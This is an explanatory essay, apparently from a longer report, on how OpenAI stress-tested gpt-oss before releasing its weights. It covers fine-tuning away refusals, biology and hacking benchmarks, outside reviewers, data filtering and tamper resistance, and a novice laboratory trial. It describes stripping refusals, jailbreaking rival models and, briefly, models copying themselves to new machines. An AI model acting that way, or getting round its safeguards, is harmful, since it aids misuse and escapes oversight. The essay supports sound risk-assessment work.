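The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good equipment for training models, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in US dollars on computing. But they lack the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Mowshowitz estimates that the computing for gpt-oss-120b itself also cost a seven-figure sum, so the money matters less here than it seems to. This attacker differs from OpenAI mainly in know-how, and an attacker with both the money and the know-how would have little need of OpenAI's weights.

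OpenAI did its adversarial fine-tuning with the same software for reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) that it uses on its own reasoning models. This gave its simulated attacker better tools than most outsiders probably had in 2025. But gpt-oss had already gone through a great deal of this training, so Wallace and colleagues expected more of it to improve particular skills without dramatically changing general ability.

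OpenAI considered two ways an attacker might fine-tune gpt-oss. The simpler is to train the model to stop refusing requests. A more sophisticated attacker might also train it to be more capable in a dangerous field. A company could do the latter unintentionally, since fine-tuning gpt-oss for general science or network defense may also make it more useful to an attacker.

OpenAI tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement, but did not try to train the model for it and so has no estimate of the worst case. A model counts as High in this category if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far from this and that a little more training would not close the gap. OpenAI did test the ordinary model and a version without refusals on research and programming tasks.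 In the model card, OpenAI reported that the gpt-oss models came within two percentage points of o4-mini at reproducing code changes made by its own engineers, and that o3 and o4-mini were still the best performers overall.

Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and kept the tuned models private. They judged that the benefit of being open about the process outweighed any help the outline would give attackers.

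### Removing the refusals

OpenAI removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment the model did as well as before on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

Fine-tuning stopped gpt-oss from refusing harmful requests, which was unsurprising because outsiders had done the same to many other open models. One test shows how refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Wallace and colleagues asked long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The model OpenAI was about to publish scored zero because it always refused to answer. After the fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts.

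### Why OpenAI compared the tuned model with o3

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss did no better than o3 on the relevant tests, OpenAI could infer that the tuned model was also below High.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. This version stood in for the help attackers might already get from closed models by using jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. They described it as an upper bound on that help, since no outsider could use it and real attackers would get less from the public version. The comparison may therefore understate how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have. For hacking, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

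The comparison depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and Greenblatt was not sure it had. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold because o3 had beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests. Wallace and colleagues also listed "available safeguards" among the factors in OpenAI's final decision about risk. If o3's safeguards affected its rating, that rating would be a poor guide to the risk of an open model, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without safeguards.

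The comparison also quickly became outdated. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, exceeded every human expert score on its biology knowledge tests.

Wallace and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see what gpt-oss would add to the open models people could already download. They did not fine-tune these models, but when one refused a question, they tried jailbreaks and repeated attempts until it answered. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently built on R1, to get some idea of how much an open model gains from web search.

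### Biology: close to o3 and short of experts in the laboratory

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned and gave it specialist material from public and private collections. A novice would have lacked the expertise to assemble some of this material. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI added training aimed at that weakness.

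Wallace and colleagues then gave the model four main tests and compared its scores with those of human experts.

| Test | What it asks | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists rarely write down | 80% for experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two |
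| ProtocolQA (open-ended) | How to fix an error in a published laboratory procedure | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | How to fix an error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | Below |

The first baseline is approximate. OpenAI wrote the questions, which cover the steps from choosing a biological agent to releasing it, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous agents. Another AI model graded the answers against detailed rubrics. A model trained on a wide range of text and able to search the web has an obvious advantage over a specialist on these questions, so outscoring the experts probably shows breadth of knowledge more than laboratory skill.

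OpenAI used two expert baselines on the tacit knowledge test. The first, 80%, is what a group of experts scores when the answer most of them chose counts as the group's answer, which cancels out many individual mistakes. The second, 63%, is the 80th percentile for individuals with a relevant PhD, meaning that about four fifths of the experts tested scored lower. All the models OpenAI tested scored between the two, so the choice of baseline determines whether they matched experts and affects OpenAI's whole argument.

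Wallace and colleagues described 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile of individual experts, while OpenAI called it a "consensus" score in the model card and gave 42% as the median score of 19 experts with PhDs. The paper's label is more likely to be right, because the experts wrote short answers and had no fixed options to vote on. The discrepancy does not affect the result, since every model also scored below the median.

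OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with PhDs wrote procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online, then described what happens when a step, such as grinding up tissue, is done incorrectly. Twelve other experts answered one question on each of 52 procedures, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. With only twelve people, that is roughly the third-best score, so a different twelve could easily have produced a different figure. TroubleshootingBench is still the most convincing of the four tests, because the models could not have memorised the procedures and the questions concern practical work.

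The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, which gives results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge too. A one-point difference is well within random variation.

Wallace and colleagues found that the tuned gpt-oss was slightly stronger on average than the other open models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within noise of all three other models on the long-form questions. On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the tuned and the untuned gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin. This result deserves more weight than the other three because TroubleshootingBench was the test closest to real laboratory work.

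OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio. They covered handling particular pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, troubleshooting in virology, and rare knowledge that only a few experts have. On average, the tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The virology test had 101 questions and the test of rare knowledge had 70, so a gap of that size is suggestive at most. (The virology test has an expert average of 22%, but those experts answered a version with images. gpt-oss can only read text, so OpenAI used the questions that didn't need them.)

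SecureBio went beyond these question sets by giving the model longer design tasks, testing it as an agent and probing it by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the tuned gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". This is consistent with the similar test scores if gpt-oss can answer a hard question about as well as o3 but is worse at the long, sustained work an attacker would need to do.

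Wallace and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether OpenAI had failed to bring out some of the model's ability. In one, they had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer, which did not help. In the other, they tested whether changes to the training data had made gpt-oss worse at biology. Besides filtering out hazardous biology, OpenAI had roughly halved the weight of several biology collections. To test the effect of the halving, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but had not had its biology data reduced in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well.

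Wallace and colleagues concluded from this that cutting the data was not an easy way to make the model safer. More hopefully, they reasoned that if the cut made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. The hopeful conclusion is less secure, because halving the amount of ordinary biology in the data is different from removing a dangerous document altogether, and nobody tested the effect of putting the removed documents back. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Greenblatt guessed that the filtering had done very little, since he would have expected good filtering to lower the virology score a lot. He still gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect.

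All these tests measure what the model can explain. A commenter with laboratory experience, replying to Greenblatt, pointed out that growing a pathogen also depends on skills that are hard to write down, such as how to hold a pipette without contaminating a sample. A high score on the other tests therefore doesn't show that a novice using the model would succeed, though a low score on troubleshooting is fairly good evidence that the model can't replace an expert. OpenAI also said that a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on sight. Patel's worry about a model that examines someone's Petri dish would not apply to gpt-oss unless the attacker paired it with a model that can read images.

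### Hacking: little gained from training

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles of the kind Meta later used in its thresholds. It reserved the professional-level puzzles for testing. The model worked in a computer terminal with standard hacking tools and could search the web, except for sites with solutions. Wallace and colleagues saw no sign that the model cheated.

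The training barely improved the model's performance. Its score on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it remained below o3 in every test. In the model card, OpenAI called the results "comparable" to o3 and put the gap on professional puzzles at 3 percentage points. Either description supports OpenAI's conclusion, because OpenAI considered o3 itself well short of High in cybersecurity.

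OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out an attack in several steps. In one, it has to exploit a badly written web server, find login details for a cloud service and use them to open a path to another machine. Four of the networks are easy and one is of medium difficulty, and all are simpler than a real company's. Every model scored 0% without hints, even with twelve attempts at each network.

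Wallace and colleagues implied that some models made progress when they had hints, while OpenAI reported in the model card that none solved any network even with hints. Both documents report that no model solved a network unaided, which is reassuring about the models of that summer. But because every model scored zero, the unaided test can't show which was closest to succeeding, or therefore whether the tuning helped.

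Wallace and colleagues had no measured expert baseline for hacking, but they expected that a security professional could get through all five networks and most of the puzzles. They treated failure as strong evidence that a model lacked necessary skills, but warned that success would not prove it had reached High capability.

OpenAI also had a plausible explanation for the lack of improvement in the hacking tests. In biology, most of the gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser. In the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused, and the browser was nearly useless to it. Even after training, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and it found something that helped in only 4% of cases. It usually failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, guessed at answers or gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work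 as an agent, and more practice on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger internal model, and had gpt-oss propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, they fitted a curve to the chance of solving a professional puzzle at least once in *k* attempts:

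chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α (alpha) describes how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so later attempts add less. In a made-up example, a model with a 10% chance per attempt would need about 13 attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success if α is 1, and about 170 if α is 0.5.

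Wallace and colleagues estimated that the tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional puzzles. They called their method naive, and the estimate's accuracy depends on the curve they used. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives 50% as the target for professional human level, so it is not quite clear which target they considered more important. Meta's 2026 thresholds also use 75%, but within ten attempts and on a different set of puzzles.

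Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. An attack on a live network would probably set off alarms long before then, but someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software can fail in private as often as they like. Wallace and colleagues accepted that a well-resourced group might do this.

### What the experiment could have missed

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons why they might have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Their training data was fairly small and patchy. It included plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with simple tools, though other researchers had got better results from systems that divide a long attack among several agents and track progress. Wallace and colleagues also didn't train the model on the documents containing dangerous knowledge that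 OpenAI had filtered out. They thought an attacker who found those documents and trained the model on them might achieve more than their own method did, since many harmful abilities depend on knowledge as well as reasoning.

Attackers with a downloaded copy have years to fill the gaps in OpenAI's testing. Later attempts to draw more capability out of open models are the best check on whether OpenAI did enough. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for what he called low or moderate effort, meaning it had not run a large research project to draw out the model's biological skills.

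The comparison with other open models, by contrast, probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser, while DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen mostly had neither and might have scored higher with the same help. This makes it more credible that the release added little, as OpenAI claimed. Greenblatt likewise thought the tests showed fairly strongly that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models for biological misuse.

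Wallace and colleagues added that test scores omit other factors that could make one model more useful to an attacker than another, including how easy it is to fine-tune and run and how often it makes things up. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a single high-end graphics processor, which makes it convenient to misuse, but OpenAI reported that it gave a wrong answer 78% of the time on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without web access. A wrong answer in the middle of a dangerous procedure would hinder a novice much more than an expert who could spot it.

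### The outside reviewers

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied AI agents that exploit software flaws, to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and they had an hour to question the researchers. The draft described a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after hearing the reviewers' comments, so their advice could change the experiments while the company could still decide against the release.

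OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Several of the resulting changes made the tests more credible, such as the addition of TroubleshootingBench, extra training on laboratory mistakes, and an updated virology test. METR also reported that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' abilities, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

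OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted the model to have several attempts at every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had already tried this in part and expected little from doing it everywhere.
- Another suggestion was to measure what an attacker could do by combining models, with a closed model answering whatever it was willing to and the open one answering the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions that make up most of its tests, so the result would reveal little about real attacks.
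- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria for High capability, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something no other test did.

The second suggestion describes how a sensible attacker would probably behave, and in its reply OpenAI effectively concedes that its tests are too benign to study that behavior.

The decision to keep ProtocolQA mattered most. METR had asked for extra checks on that test because it was the only one of the original four on which o3 fell short of experts. (METR seems to have used the lower of the two baselines for tacit knowledge, since no model reached the 80% consensus score.) By the same count, the tuned gpt-oss also appears to have beaten the experts on three of the four. Without ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have had much less basis for rating either model below High. Keeping it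 was defensible, because finding out why an experiment failed is a large part of laboratory work, and when OpenAI built a better test of that skill, o3 and gpt-oss fell short of experts there too. Still, the biology rating rested largely on one kind of task, and on OpenAI's view that a model has to be good at it to count as High.

METR could not check that view against OpenAI's unpublished criteria. It suggested that OpenAI publish its thresholds and keep them the same across models, or at least show any changes to the public or to reviewers before testing begins.

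METR made 17 of the recommendations and called 6 of them urgent. It wrote that OpenAI had counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI listed as implemented but METR considered only partly addressed.

METR's review was deliberately narrow: OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, that would improve the elicitation or the tests, and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This kept the review practical but ruled out slow work, such as a study of what novices can achieve in a laboratory with the model's help. METR also had no mandate to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example was a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker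 who downloaded those weights would benefit from work far beyond their own budget. With a closed model, the developer could refuse to sell the start-up that much fine-tuning, or could keep the resulting model on its own servers.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. It reported that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked for one substantive cut. METR's discussion of the criteria for High had mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Readers therefore cannot find out what OpenAI changed on the one point where METR was still dissatisfied.

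The public learned of SecureBio's findings on gpt-oss from OpenAI's summary. SecureBio has since begun to publish its own reports on some of OpenAI's models. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, SecureBio said that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the most out of the model but that SecureBio had kept control of how it tested. Greenblatt thought OpenAI had chosen its reviewers fairly and should keep consulting them. He guessed that the reviewers were mostly satisfied with the quality of the tests after the changes, but he could not tell whether they agreed with OpenAI's interpretation of the results.

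### How OpenAI has used the results since

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the experiments and agreed that the tuned model was below High. OpenAI later applied the same conclusion to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that sort content according to a policy the user supplies. OpenAI said in its *gpt oss safeguard technical report* that it did not need a new worst-case estimate because it had fine-tuned these models from gpt-oss without adding any biology or cybersecurity data. That is reasonable if the original estimate was right, but if it was too low, the mistake now applies to a second set of weights that OpenAI cannot recall.

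Wallace and colleagues presented the study again in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The abstract describes the same experiments and findings but ends differently. In the launch-day version, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they wrote that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The new sentence makes a claim that other researchers can test and no longer mentions the experiment's role in OpenAI's decision.

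## Can testing before release make up for having no recall?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker would and judged it to be below High capability. Because OpenAI cannot recall the weights, how reassuring that judgement is depends on how long it stays true. One view is that if a skilled and well-funded team can't make a model dangerous, real attackers won't manage it either, so a recall would be unnecessary. The opposing view is that the result may not last, because OpenAI used the tools, data and computing power available at the time, and people will still have the weights as all three improve.

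### The case for trusting a strong attack

Wallace and colleagues wanted to find "the ceiling for adversarial misuse" of gpt-oss, and OpenAI stressed in the model card that the team had used OpenAI's "field-leading training stack". The case for relying on such a test holds if later attackers improve on OpenAI's attempt by less than the gap between the tuned model and the danger level, even if OpenAI didn't find the true maximum.

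There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit on a model's abilities. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how a small amount of fine-tuning got a model to reason at length, and concludes that the ability was already there. On this account, a model acquires its abilities in pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which it learns from a vast amount of text, and later training and prompting only bring them out. If so, fixed weights limit what a model can do, and a thorough test can get close to that limit.

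People who download a model's weights can resume pretraining. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making a model more reliable at what it could already do (elicitation) from extending what it can do (creation). A strong simulated attack is decent evidence about elicitation but much weaker evidence about creation, which depends on what somebody adds later.

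Another reason to treat pre-release testing as only a snapshot is that it can miss a model's worst behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on that behaviour, because a better attack may exist. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) warns that a flawed assessment creates a false sense of security, and calls for tests that consider more of what an attacker might try.

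### What 367 attempts would cost later

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. If each attempt cost a hypothetical $10 in computing, 367 attempts at one puzzle would cost $3,670. If the price per attempt then fell tenfold, they would cost $367, even with no change to the model.

Cheaper computing doesn't change the number of attempts, but better tools could. They might raise the chance of success on a single attempt, or record failed approaches so that the model repeats fewer mistakes. In the formula Wallace and colleagues used, the first change raises *p* and the second raises α. The example below starts with a *p* of 7% and an α of 0.5 because those values would give roughly 367 attempts. Both values and the prices are assumptions.

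| Situation | Attempts per puzzle | Price per attempt | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 367 | $10 | $3,670 |
| Computing becomes ten times cheaper | 367 | $1 | $367 |
| Tools also double *p* to 14% | 85 | $1 | $85 |
| Tools also raise α to 0.6 | 41 | $1 | $41 |

Every row in the table shows something that helps an attacker who can fail without being detected. An attacker on a live network needs the better tools, because making each attempt cheaper doesn't make 367 attempts any harder to detect.

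The formula may also be too pessimistic about safety because it assumes that the model will eventually solve any puzzle if it keeps trying. A model that lacks a necessary skill could keep failing, however cheap the attempts become, until someone supplies that skill.

### How far later methods raise an old model

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 ways to improve a model after pretraining. They generally used less than 1% of the computing needed for pretraining, and improved the model about as much as five times more pretraining would have. OpenAI had already used several such methods on gpt-oss, including fine-tuning and tools, so attackers can't expect to add the full gain to the released model.

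Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. They asked stronger models to build a harness, meaning the code and prompts around a model, for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The task was to answer questions about what people in a story know, believe or want, and the builders could practise on 5% of the questions. With the best harness, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.49 to 0.91.

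Most of the gain came from using ordinary code for unreliable steps of reasoning, sorting questions by type and enforcing the answer format. These methods suit puzzles with a regular structure, and one of the four benchmarks could be solved almost entirely by rules. A contaminated cell culture can't be dealt with this way, and hacking falls somewhere in between. A good harness could manage time and tools for gpt-oss, which had trouble with both. OpenAI tried a simple harness that barely helped, but it did not have the models of 2026 to build a better one.

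Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer better support for the idea of a ceiling in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores for thousands of models released between 2022 and 2026 and estimated the best score to expect from a given amount of pretraining. On four of six benchmarks, including hard science questions and broad knowledge, ceilings estimated from older models held for newer ones to within about two percentage points. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, mainly for models with the most pretraining.

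This study compared different models with similar amounts of pretraining rather than applying new methods to one old model, and it used standard tests without custom harnesses. Still, if two years of better training recipes barely raised the limit on science questions, later fine-tuning alone probably won't raise it much either. Zhang and colleagues also found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the limit on knowledge tests, but well below it in mathematics and following instructions.

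OpenAI's test results for gpt-oss may hold up differently in biology and hacking. Biology depends heavily on knowledge, so those scores may stay fairly accurate, but the margin below the High threshold was thin, since METR considered o3 close to it and the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3. Hacking depends more on reasoning and persistence, where later methods seem to help more, but OpenAI's margin there was wide to begin with.

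Developers rarely say how much margin they leave for later improvements in a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, asks for the size of this margin. It adds that reasoning models need particular care because users can often get better results by paying for more computing. A developer that releases open weights cannot recall them if its first estimate of the margin proves too small.

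### Whether missing knowledge stays missing

A developer would have less need to predict future attackers if dangerous knowledge were absent from the weights and hard to put back. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data that excluded documents about potentially dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

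They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). In a 2026 review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Casper and colleagues found that even the best defences added after pretraining last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 training steps was "not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They placed more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material. The research dataset they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous dataset should be harder to assemble.

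Casper and colleagues were unsure how much of an obstacle the data would be. The obstacle could also shrink as scientists publish more and AI models get better at writing training material. OpenAI has already used o3 to produce some of the biology exercises for its gpt-oss experiment.

When an attacker does have the data, filtering can be cheap to reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, but fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. One run cost about $50. Larger models needed more compute to recover, which is mildly encouraging. At the same price per hour, the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* would have cost about $170.

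Filtering has another weakness, which becomes more serious as search tools improve. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could answer questions about the biology missing from its training data if they gave it a relevant passage. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no combination of defences they tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents. They pointed out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model much, which is true for a single fact but less so for a project that combines dozens of papers.

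In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training a model to be bad at medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while it was still learning everything else. At one billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a filtered one to match an unfiltered model at predicting the text of medical papers. That is a large gain, but the model was less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b.

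Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, challenged how researchers measure tamper resistance. The same model can exist in many mathematically equivalent forms, which give identical answers but learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues converted one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models to another form without training or extra data. The converted model then learned its training questions about as well as the unfiltered model, reaching 69% in the same short run. They could also make the unfiltered model look resistant.

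Their experiment was small, with three runs of each version. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54% against 60%. But they also proved a more general point by constructing a simple model that held no information about a task yet recovered it in a single training step. A model's lack of knowledge at release therefore doesn't, by itself, guarantee that it will learn slowly. The 20-fold figure from *DETER* needs the same check before a developer relies on it.

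On this evidence, filtering is worth doing before an open release because it costs little and deters attackers who lack data or patience. Nobody has shown that it will stop a determined group for as long as the weights exist.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Test scores are also an indirect measure of danger. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) doubted that anyone could confidently rule out that models such as o3 would substantially help people make weapons. o3 had outscored expert virologists on the public test he considered best. He guessed that open models which clearly gave amateurs such help would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Even so, he thought the benefit to safety research might outweigh those deaths, and he later took a similar view of gpt-oss.

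*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began the same month and measured the help directly. Over eight weeks, 153 volunteers with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as keeping human cells alive and assembling DNA. Half had the internet without AI, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

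Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

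This trial is the best public evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable novices to do the work of virologists. It is relevant to gpt-oss because the volunteers could use o3, the model OpenAI compared gpt-oss against. If o3 and its rivals together helped this little, gpt-oss, which can't process images, would probably have helped a novice no more that summer. But OpenAI could not have relied on this result when it released the weights, because the trial ended 17 days later.

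The trial is weaker evidence about later years. The volunteers had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People will get better at using these tools, and somebody may connect an old model to laboratory equipment or to software that checks its DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for these reasons. They also did not test a model fine-tuned for the work.

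### Attackers and behaviour the tests left out

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should specify much more precisely which attackers they have in mind. Wallace and colleagues were more precise than most, stating their attacker's skills and seven-figure budget. But that budget limits the danger only if attackers start from OpenAI's original weights. They might instead start from a version that a richer organisation has retrained and published, as in METR's example of the biology start-up.

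OpenAI's adversarial training also focused on people using the model as a tool. It did not train gpt-oss to copy itself to new machines or keep itself running without human help. That was a sensible omission in 2025, since gpt-oss struggled even with simple simulated networks. But Greenblatt said open release would probably become harmful once models had this ability, along with the ability to speed up AI research significantly. Both abilities depend on working reliably over long periods, and a better harness may improve that reliability without any change to the weights.

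### What would settle the question

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that researchers still didn't understand well how much simple modifications could increase an open model's abilities. The only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release was gpt-oss. Meta promised such tests the following month, but developers can't tell from a test before release how long its result will hold.

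Repeating the test each year would show whether gpt-oss-120b could be made more dangerous than it could at release. A new team could take the original weights and try to make them as dangerous as possible with the same budget, using whatever tools, data and stronger models had become available. The team would need fresh test questions, and the danger threshold would have to stay where OpenAI set it in 2025. A second team could start from the most capable modified version published. For biology, the best measure would be another laboratory trial, larger than the one Hong and colleagues ran, in which novices used the retrained model with current tools.

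If the model crossed the threshold within a few years, the original test would have failed as a substitute for recall. If several old models stayed well below it, developers could estimate how much ability later methods are likely to add, and release only models that test at least that far below the threshold. OpenAI is in the best position to start because it has the tuned models and knows its own unpublished threshold.

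## Does it matter that similar models are already available?

If someone works out in 2028 how to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous, stronger open models may already have been free to download for years. Meta and OpenAI both defended their releases by comparing their models with what was already available. Meta compared Llama 3.1 with web search, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 and the open models of mid-2025.

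These comparisons measure marginal risk, which is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm if people had only existing models and tools. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available. Suppose fraudsters steal $100 million a year with existing models, then all switch to a new one and steal $103 million. The full $103 million reflects the new model's absolute risk, but its marginal risk is only $3 million.

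### When equivalent weights are already public

If an equally capable set of weights is already public, withholding a second set prevents hardly any attacks, because attackers will use the first. It also deprives students, small companies and security researchers of the second set. Permanence strengthens this argument because published weights will still be available next year, whereas an attacker who depends on a closed model might lose access overnight, as everyone lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

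The main academic statement of the argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors, one of them from Meta, accepted that open release is irreversible. They wanted anyone who warned about open models to show how much those models added to existing dangers, and they adapted a six-step method from computer security:

1. Name the attacker, the attacker's resources and the method of attack.
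2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show, on its own, that open models have made anything worse.

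They also worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for this, and attackers had already used automated tools for decades. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any expertise.

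Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that people would go on misusing the existing image models even if future ones had robust safeguards. A company publishing a similar model today could truthfully say that withholding it would prevent little misuse, though the companies that published the first image models could not have said so.

The US government took much the same approach. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1, NTIA advised the government to watch for emerging risks but not to restrict open weights "for currently available systems". According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, NTIA found insufficient evidence to justify restrictions. The news site FedScoop reported that the agency also wanted the government to be ready to act if the risks grew.

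A central question for NTIA was whether policy should address open models or the underlying risks. If someone could get help with a pathogen from an open model, a closed one or a search engine, screening orders for synthetic DNA would protect against misuse in all three cases, while restricting weights would address only the first.

NTIA's advice was reasonable for the models of July 2024. Its weakness is that if a government notices a danger only after the weights are published, it can't undo that release, even if it blocks further ones. Monitoring therefore has to detect the danger before publication.

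### How small steps reach a danger line

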